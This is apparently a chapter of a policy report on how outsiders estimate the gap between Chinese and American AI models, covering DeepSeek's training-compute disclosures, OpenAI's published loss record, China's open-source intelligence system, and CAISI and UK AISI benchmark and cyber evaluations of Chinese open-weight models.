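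The calculation also can't show whether DeepSeek used banned chips, because the H100, which Nvidia could not legally sell to China, has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H800. The main difference is that the H800 has slower connections to other chips. DeepSeek put much effort into hiding delays in communication between chips, which is some indirect evidence that it used H800s, since this work helps most on hardware with slow connections. The evidence is weak, however, because the work would have helped on H100s too.

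### What DeepSeek left out, and how readers misread the cost

DeepSeek stated that its cost figure covered only the official training of V3 and excluded earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers change or remove one part of a design to see what it contributes. The figure therefore omits the cost of failed designs, salaries and chip purchases. DeepSeek also said that the final run had no unrecoverable setbacks, but a smooth final run usually follows many smaller runs that had more problems.

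DeepSeek described its data only as diverse and high-quality and did not name the sources, so readers could not tell whether it included output from American models. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from an early model in the R1 series, and DeepSeek did not say what that model cost to build.

The biggest gap for a foreign government was DeepSeek's total hardware. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips for one run, but not how many it had in total or where it had bought them. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including the versions made for China. That is an outside guess, but it shows that the total could be far higher than 2,048. In September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1, DeepSeek disclosed that turning V3 into R1 had cost a further $294,000 and acknowledged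 that it also owned A100s and had used them in preparatory work.

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, erasing almost $600 billion of its value. By then many commentators were quoting the $5.6 million cost of training V3 as the price of R1, or even of everything DeepSeek had built, and comparing it with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres. But $5.6 million was what it would cost to rent the chips for one successful run, while the data centres would serve many models and millions of customers for years.

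The mistake also appears in the research literature. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), a comparison of the GPT and DeepSeek families, compares V3's $5–6 million training cost with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published a training cost for GPT-4o. The $100 million figure is similar to one that its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned in 2023 for a different model, GPT-4, and nobody outside OpenAI knows which expenses he included.

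Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, offered a closer comparison in an essay that January. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of similar ability, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that DeepSeek's saving was roughly in line with the industry's falling costs. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls, so he had reasons to play down the achievement. Still, by his figures V3 was several times cheaper than an American equivalent, not hundreds of times.

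All the numbers behind the shock had been public for a month. On the day DeepSeek released V3, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told his large social media following that the company had trained it on "a joke of a budget", and he gave the number of chips and the cost. Specialists understood at once, but investors reacted only after R1 came out on 20 January and DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

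### What Chinese reports disclose in 2026

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) provides enough data for the first half of the same calculation. V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3's. The smaller V4 Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion training tokens, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than V3.

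The second half is harder. DeepSeek put V3's chip-hours in the abstract and its cost in the introduction. Neither figure appears in V4's abstract or introduction, and V4's table of contents lists no section like the earlier one on computing clusters. The table compares the opening pages of the two reports, with a dash for each figure that DeepSeek gave there for V3 but not for V4 Pro.

| Quantity | V3 (2024) | V4 Pro (2026) | Can outsiders check it from the weights? |
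|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.6 trillion | Yes |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 49 billion | Yes |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 33 trillion | No |
| Chip-hours | 2.788 million H800-hours | – | No |
| Size of cluster | 2,048 chips | – | No |
| Cost at rental prices | $5.576 million | – | No |

Without a figure for chip-hours, an analyst has to assume how fast each chip ran. If V4 Pro's pretraining had run at V3's speed per chip, it would have taken about 7.9 million H800-hours, or more than five months on a cluster the size of V3's. But DeepSeek may have used more chips, newer chips or Chinese ones, and an analyst cannot tell which from an estimate of total compute. The difference matters for export controls because a run on smuggled Nvidia chips would call for a different policy than a run on Huawei chips.

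The rule has also become less complete. V3's post-training took 5,000 chip-hours, less than 0.2% of the total. For V4, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a separate expert model for each of several fields, such as mathematics and coding. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and learns from the ones that score well. DeepSeek then trained a single model to imitate the experts. A count of pretraining tokens misses the computing used in these steps, so for recent models the result is best read as a minimum.

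For Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, the released files likewise let anyone count the parameters and see how many are active, but analysts must still take the developer's word for the number of training tokens. Judging by its version number, GLM-5.2 probably builds on an earlier GLM-5 model, so an analyst must also decide whether to count the computing used to train that one. The training infrastructure that Moonshot released with K3 can show how efficiently its software uses chips, but not how many chips Moonshot has or how long it ran them.

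DeepSeek was fairly candid about V4 Pro's standing. It wrote that the model fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning tests, which suggested a lag of about three to six months. The model's published scores seemed to imply a lag of only two months, while CAISI measured eight.

### What founders say about the gap

Founders sometimes talk about subjects that their companies' reports avoid. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet Waves in July 2024, six months before the market shock, that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing as the best foreign ones for the same result, and attributed half of the disadvantage to less efficient training and half to less efficient use of data. Bloomberg reported that Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai,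 told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that the gap with the United States might be widening, despite the excitement about Chinese open models.

Founders also correct false impressions. When press reports in November 2025 put the training cost of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking at $4.6 million, its founder Yang Zhilin replied in an online question session that the number was not official and that training costs were hard to quantify because research and experiments made up a large part of them. The V3 report had included the same caveat, but most readers missed it.

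Liang's remark that China has five percent of American compute and is two years behind requires more caution. It apparently comes from a closed meeting with potential investors in May 2026. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) reports that transcripts of the nearly four-hour discussion leaked in July and spread widely on Chinese social media, and that DeepSeek did not confirm they were authentic. Accounts of what he said also differ. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) gives the lag as six to 18 months and the main cause as limited computing power, not talent. The two figures may refer to different things, such as the lag in models and the lag in computing capacity.

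Some of what Liang reportedly said can be compared with DeepSeek's own publications. TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026) ("DeepSeek's founder says Huawei can shake off Nvidia in a year") reports that he told the investors the company's computing power could support only models on the order of ten billion parameters. This is plainly wrong if he meant total parameters, since V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion. It makes sense only if he meant active parameters, of which V4 Flash has 13 billion and V4 Pro 49 billion.

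The five percent figure is harder to test, because American companies do not publish their training compute either. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025. V4 Pro's pretraining comes to about two percent of that. The compute used to train one model is a poor guide to how much a country owns, and Epoch's estimate includes a large amount of reinforcement learning that the V4 figure leaves out. But the comparison supports Liang's general point that Chinese developers work with far less compute.

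Founders' motives make their statements harder to interpret. A founder raising money to buy chips has a reason to stress that chips are what his company lacks. But saying that sanctions hurt could encourage Washington to tighten them, which a Chinese founder presumably does not want. Private remarks are less likely to be meant for foreign governments. The leak does not count as unplanned transparency, because DeepSeek did not publish it, but the 2024 interview and the conference remarks do.

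### What OpenAI's loss record shows a Chinese reader

Chinese analysts cannot do the V3 calculation for the leading American models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish neither parameter counts nor the number of training tokens. In November 2026, however, OpenAI released a different measure of its progress when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

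Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate a model's loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model the first three words and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in a set of texts, then averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities. A lower loss means better prediction. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores mean that the models gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37, 40 and 47 percent, respectively.

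In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and a colleague at METR plotted the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 against their release dates. OpenAI had measured thirteen models on the same collection of its own code, which it had held back from training. The researchers fitted two straight lines with a break in February 2026, leaving out a model that OpenAI had not yet released. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, a 7.1-fold acceleration.

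The meaning of this arithmetic is disputed. Two straight lines only roughly describe an uneven record. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about as large as the whole decline along the first line, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the score then hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens during that period, and its figures may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog, doubted this but noted that OpenAI had admitted its test data set was small.

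A second objection concerns the cause of the steep rise. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) accepts the numbers but argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together, and that date is close to METR's break. If gw is right, the line is steep because a delay ended, and it will flatten again. If the cause is AI speeding up AI research, the line may stay steep. A planner in Beijing would want to know which explanation is correct but cannot tell from the published record alone. Raschka wished for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the gain came from using more compute.

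The measure also misses a large part of progress. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure the missing part using open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal loss, capability still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. Nobody knows whether the same proportion holds for closed models.

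Ivanov could do this because anyone can compute the loss of a model whose weights are public. OpenAI could measure the loss of DeepSeek's base models on its private code and place them on its own curve. DeepSeek cannot do the reverse, because it has neither OpenAI's models nor the test data, and losses measured on different texts are not comparable. So a Chinese laboratory can see from the chart that OpenAI sped up in 2026, but not how far behind it is.

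Pachocki wrote that publication would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. He was writing for other developers, whom he hoped to persuade to adopt common limits based on loss. The transparency this gave the Chinese government was therefore still unplanned. Kaplan replied twelve days later with Anthropic's own loss curve, remarking that laboratories rarely share such data.

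### Mathematics from an unreleased model

Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026) that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. A developer can normally hide an unreleased model completely, but any mathematician in China could read this one's work and judge how hard it was.

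The manuscripts are stronger evidence than a benchmark score because a proof can be checked without access to its author. About 45 percent of them came with code that lets a computer verify every step, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). A laboratory can raise a benchmark score by choosing flattering tests or training a model on the answers, but it cannot fake a solution to a previously unsolved problem. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

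The success rate also matters, because the successes alone do not show whether a model solves most open problems or only a small share of them. Mowshowitz noted in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore made progress on roughly one in eleven. The single prompts suggest that people did little to steer the work. The manuscripts do not show how much computing power each attempt used, so a rival cannot tell whether it has enough to do the same.

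Readers can also combine the two publications. From the labels on OpenAI's loss chart, gw guessed that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, had solved a major mathematical problem, and concluded that five or six months separated that model from Spud. Wade Holland used the same kind of reasoning on Soviet computers, and it can go wrong in the same way if a reader misidentifies one of the pieces.

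American companies hold back what would help a competitor most. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could accelerate other developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. A Chinese reader can therefore learn METR's judgement and roughly what kinds of evidence lay behind it, but has little means of checking that judgement.

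### How China collects foreign scientific literature

Chinese laboratories read American work directly, as the references in their papers show. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters that Keller Jordan and other researchers in the United States published in 2024 and that Moonshot adapted to large models the next year. For the step in which one model learns from several experts, *DeepSeek-V4* cites a 2025 publication by the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Both ideas reached a leading Chinese model within about two years, whereas Soviet institutes often took much longer to adopt American ideas.

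The Chinese state has collected foreign research systematically since the 1950s. In 1956 the government founded the central body for this work, the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC), which now belongs to the Ministry of Science and Technology. Until 1992 its Chinese name contained the word *qingbao*, which can mean information or intelligence. The government then replaced it with *xinxi*, which means only information. ISTIC gathers foreign journals, conference papers and reports, and prepares studies for officials and researchers. Ministries, provinces and the armed forces have similar institutes.

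The fullest Chinese account of the method is *Sources and Techniques of Obtaining National Defense Science and Technology Intelligence*, a 1991 textbook by Huo Zhongwen and Wang Zongxiao, two specialists at the military's information centre. They wrote that open material could supply 80 percent or more of what China needed, and that satellites, eavesdropping and agents had to supply the rest. That figure is an estimate by people whose profession was reading open sources, rather than a measurement. Much of the book is practical advice on American sources, such as the technical reports of the Defense Department, NASA and the Department of Energy. Huo and Wang argued that a patient reader could outline a secret from many small public facts, which is also how the CIA and RAND had worked.

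Western analysts have relied heavily on such texts. *Chinese Industrial Espionage* (2013), by Hannas, Mulvenon and Puglisi, describes both the open collection system and the theft of secrets. In *China's STI Operations* (2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hannas and Chang argue that China turns to open sources first, whereas American agencies use them mainly to support secret reporting. Hannas and Chang wanted Washington to create a national centre for the same work, so they had a reason to make the Chinese system look impressive. The missed Sputnik announcement also showed that a large system is not necessarily effective.

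Much less is known about these institutes' work on AI, though some of it is public. In May 2023 a research centre at ISTIC published a survey of large language models that counted 79 Chinese models with more than a billion parameters. ISTIC has also helped to produce an index comparing countries' AI capacity. *Artificial Eyes* (2025), by the American security company Recorded Future, used patents and purchasing records to argue that the Chinese armed forces were adapting language models, including DeepSeek's, to sort and summarise open material. If these tools work, the effort of translating and sorting, which limited the CIA in the 1950s, will limit China far less.

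Officials' conclusions are mostly not public. Unlike CAISI, the Chinese institutes write largely for ministries and the armed forces. American readers can tell from a *Qiushi* essay or an article by the minister of state security that someone in Beijing follows American disclosures. But they can seldom find out whether a Chinese analyst took OpenAI's loss record as proof of a lasting acceleration or, like gw, as a sign that the company was catching up after two bad years.

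## Testing a rival's downloaded models

When a Chinese company releases a model's weights, American officials at CAISI can run the model on tests they choose, so they do not have to rely on what the company writes about it.

### Why a copy is better evidence than a report

CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so neither developer could see the questions, recognise the tester or adjust its model during the test.

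Held-out benchmarks keep their questions secret because questions that appear on the internet often end up in training data, and a high score may then reflect only memorized answers. A tester who sends the questions to a developer's API can no longer be sure that they are secret. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, so it can use the same questions again on the next Chinese model. It reached the closed American models through cloud services, so its questions are safer with Chinese models than with American ones.

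A downloaded copy also lasts, so researchers can give old weights a new test years later.

Testers who run a model themselves can also underestimate its ability by using the wrong settings, and a tester who hoped for a low score might not look hard for the mistake. CAISI used the developers' recommended settings and checked that it could reproduce some of their published scores. For the mathematics tests, it gave GLM-5.2 a prompt written by Z.ai. Without that prompt, the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower, which is more than the difference between GLM-5.2 and the best American models on the same tests.

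### CAISI's mandate and its evaluations

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to study leading Chinese models and publish evaluations of them. CAISI must also assess the capabilities, security flaws and adoption of "adversary" systems in general, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025). The government has since renamed CAISI, but the web page under its new name, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists these tasks. All its evaluations of Chinese models so far have appeared under the old name.

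The first evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

CAISI next tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model to date, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. K2 Thinking narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on problems from a Stanford mathematics contest, by 93 percent to 92, but solved only 40 percent of the hacking challenges in a benchmark called Cybench, while GPT-5 solved 74 percent. In CAISI's later evaluations, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 also nearly matched US models on exam questions but did clearly worse on long practical tasks.

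CAISI published evaluations of V4 Pro in May 2026, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, and GLM-5.3 in September. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put a new executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (2026). Senator Budd praised CAISI that month for publicly comparing Chinese and American models (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that CAISI had no permanent director and no longer published findings on censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026)).

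The White House can therefore end publication of these findings without affecting the release of model weights. American officials would still have the test results, but the public and the Chinese developers would not. In early December 2026, GLM-5.3 was still the latest Chinese model on NIST's list of updates, although Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro in November.

### How CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro

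CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains. Two, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, were held out. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract visual puzzles, and CAISI used a set that the benchmark's makers have shown to only a few outsiders. In PortBench, which CAISI built, the model must rewrite a working program in a different programming language. The table compares V4 Pro's results with those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

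| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
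| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| All | Overall score | 800 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

A plain average of the percentages would be misleading, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and older models have not taken all of them. CAISI instead adapted item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for scoring human exams. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is the logistic function of the difference:

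p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. This method lets CAISI compare models that were tested on different benchmarks.

A model's odds of success on a task, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI rescaled ability so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of success.

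GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than V4 Pro. Each 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task are 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times V4 Pro's. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 and V4 Pro's are 1/12.5, or 0.08, which is a probability of 0.08/1.08, or about 7 percent. The margins of error on the two scores give a range of roughly 6 to 9 percent.

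The same gap looks much smaller on easy tasks. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 99 percent of the time, V4 Pro should solve it about 89 percent of the time. This is one reason the two models are close on the science and mathematics tests in the table, even though their overall scores are far apart.

CAISI plotted the models' scores against their release dates to express the gap in months. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own figures showed a two-month lag, based on benchmarks that DeepSeek chose. On those benchmarks, V4 Pro looked roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. By CAISI's scores, V4 Pro would solve only a quarter of the tasks that Opus 4.6 has an even chance of solving.

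An eight-month lag means that the American model with the same score came out eight months earlier. It does not show that DeepSeek will match GPT-5.5 eight months after GPT-5.5's release, because that depends on how fast each country's models improve from here.

### Disputes over the eight months

Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench's questions, and CAISI had not yet released a full description of the test when it published the V4 Pro result. Outsiders therefore have to trust CAISI on that part of the score, much as readers of a technical report have to trust the developer. Publishing the questions would let critics check them, but it would also let developers train models on them.

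How CAISI weighted the benchmarks also affects the result. It counted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond are each alone in their domain, so each makes up a fifth of the overall score. PortBench is one of two in its domain, so it makes up a tenth. Half the score comes from these three benchmarks, on which V4 Pro trailed furthest. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the other six and came within five points of it on the remaining two. CAISI also ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond on V4 Pro and estimated the rest of that score statistically.

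Weighting the tests differently could easily have produced a smaller gap. But giving more weight to the mathematics tests, on which V4 Pro did best, would not show that the models are closer in ability, because those tests are now so easy for leading models that the scores hardly differ.

CAISI answers that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select them based on their results. That rules out dropping tests on which a Chinese model did well, but the benchmarks could still have favoured American models from the start, for instance because American companies put more effort into the kinds of work they cover.

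The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* (2026) suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It also noted that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, while an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, shows a roughly constant one. Both charts could be right, because a constant lag in months becomes a growing gap in points if both countries speed up.

Lutnick's remarks about DeepSeek hurt CAISI's reputation for neutrality, but its later findings have not all favoured the American side. In September 2025 it found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than a comparable American one, but in May 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. In July it placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, a model only six months older.

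The fall from eight months to six does not prove that China was catching up that spring. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 included no test of abstract reasoning, which had counted heavily against V4 Pro. The two models scored within about two percentage points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks that the evaluations share. GLM-5.2 was clearly better only at the hacking challenges.

Developers' claims about their own models tend to look weakest on held-out tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test made from real software faults, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 87. On PortBench, a held-out test, they scored 42 and 61, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai could have got a better impression from its own tests without cheating, because a company naturally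 improves its model on the benchmarks it watches, and those gains may not carry over to other work.

### The cyber tests of Kimi K3

For their July 2026 tests of Kimi K3's hacking ability, CAISI and UK AISI used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real security flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a version of V8 that still contains it and builds the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, and the leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026). The most serious kind of attack lets the attacker run any program on the target. UK AISI and CAISI found that the best American models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 for none.

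The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven.

One success in ten is still a serious result for a model that anyone can download, because an attacker with a private copy can keep trying. But the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

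*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) describes tests that the security company Irregular ran on its own copy of Kimi K3. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete any of the multi-stage attacks in Irregular's CyScenarioBench. No publicly evaluated model, open or closed, had completed one by the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so in early 2026. Kimi K3 solved nothing in a harder set built on real software. Irregular's tests differed from those of the two governments but produced the same ranking, with Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 and below the best closed models.

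### GLM-5.3 and the speed of change

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2, and withheld the weights for two more weeks during safety evaluations, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). In *GLM-5.3*, its Hugging Face description of the model, Z.ai wrote that the two models had the same base and that every gain came from post-training. It also claimed that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on tests of the ability to build attacks, and that this ability had grown faster than the company expected.

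Japan's AI Safety Institute confirmed this claim in its own tests, published on 30 October, which found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) ("Chinese open AI GLM-5.3 has more than twice its predecessor's ability to write attack code"). Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).

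*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, reports that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without help. Anthropic had first reported this ability in its own Mythos Preview, about four months before GLM-5.3 came out. The paper also cites an assessment by CAISI, which rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, so its findings alone would call for some caution. But three other groups, in three countries if Irregular counts as Israeli, tested the same model files and also found the model strong.

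Evaluations also go out of date quickly because the models are improving so rapidly. CAISI took about three weeks to assess GLM-5.2, and Z.ai replaced the model five weeks after that. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in *Red Lines* (2026) that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. Three days would be enough to run automated benchmarks, but probably not to find out why a model failed.

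### Other estimates of the gap

UK AISI made its own estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it, and V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 performed like a model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. It warned that its set-up probably underestimates open models slightly. It also warned that the new figures do not show whether open models will match the large jump closed models made in April 2026.

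Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The estimate was based on an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Estimate | Date | Ability compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2026 | General, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| CAISI, V4 Pro | May 2026 | General | 8 months |
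| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| *Red Lines* | 2026 | General | 3–12 months |

Other estimates express the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent.

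A model can score only a few points lower than another and still be many months behind it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96, which means V4 Pro made two and a half times as many mistakes. As both countries' models approach full marks on a test, the gap between their scores has to shrink, regardless of how the models compare on harder work.

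Most of the direct tests of models released in the first half of 2026 are consistent with a lag of about four to eight months. The larger figures come from long tasks and held-out questions. The lag may have changed since then. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months, and pointed to export controls and American action against distillation.

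### What a copy cannot show

All these estimates compare released models, but companies in both countries have others. OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts came from a model that nobody outside could use, and Alibaba rents out Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights. Differences in how long companies wait before release can also distort the estimates. If American companies held finished models for three months and Chinese companies for one, an eight-month lag between releases would mean a ten-month lag between finished models.

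American officials can test some models that their own companies have not released to the public. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected security teams, scored 57 percent on ExploitBench when CAISI tested it. GPT-5.5, which was publicly available, scored 41 percent, and GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 21 percent. The American lead on this test is therefore 36 percentage points if Mythos Preview counts and 20 if it does not. CAISI has no such access to unreleased Chinese models, so an official who compares the best American model, released or not, with the best Chinese download may overestimate the lead.

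The weights also contain no record of the chips or data that produced them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged in July 2026 that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US export controls cover. Nobody can confirm or refute this by running Kimi K3.

### Distillation

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distillation, saying it had trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

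Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks with the United States, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026). In the same report, an unnamed American official said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

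A benchmark score measures what a model can do, whatever the source of its ability. That is enough to judge how dangerous the model is today, but not to forecast the gap between American and Chinese models. If Chinese models get much of their ability from training on American models' outputs, the gap should widen when American companies block access. If they get little that way, blocking access will change little, and an official who dismissed Chinese scores as copied will have underestimated the competition.

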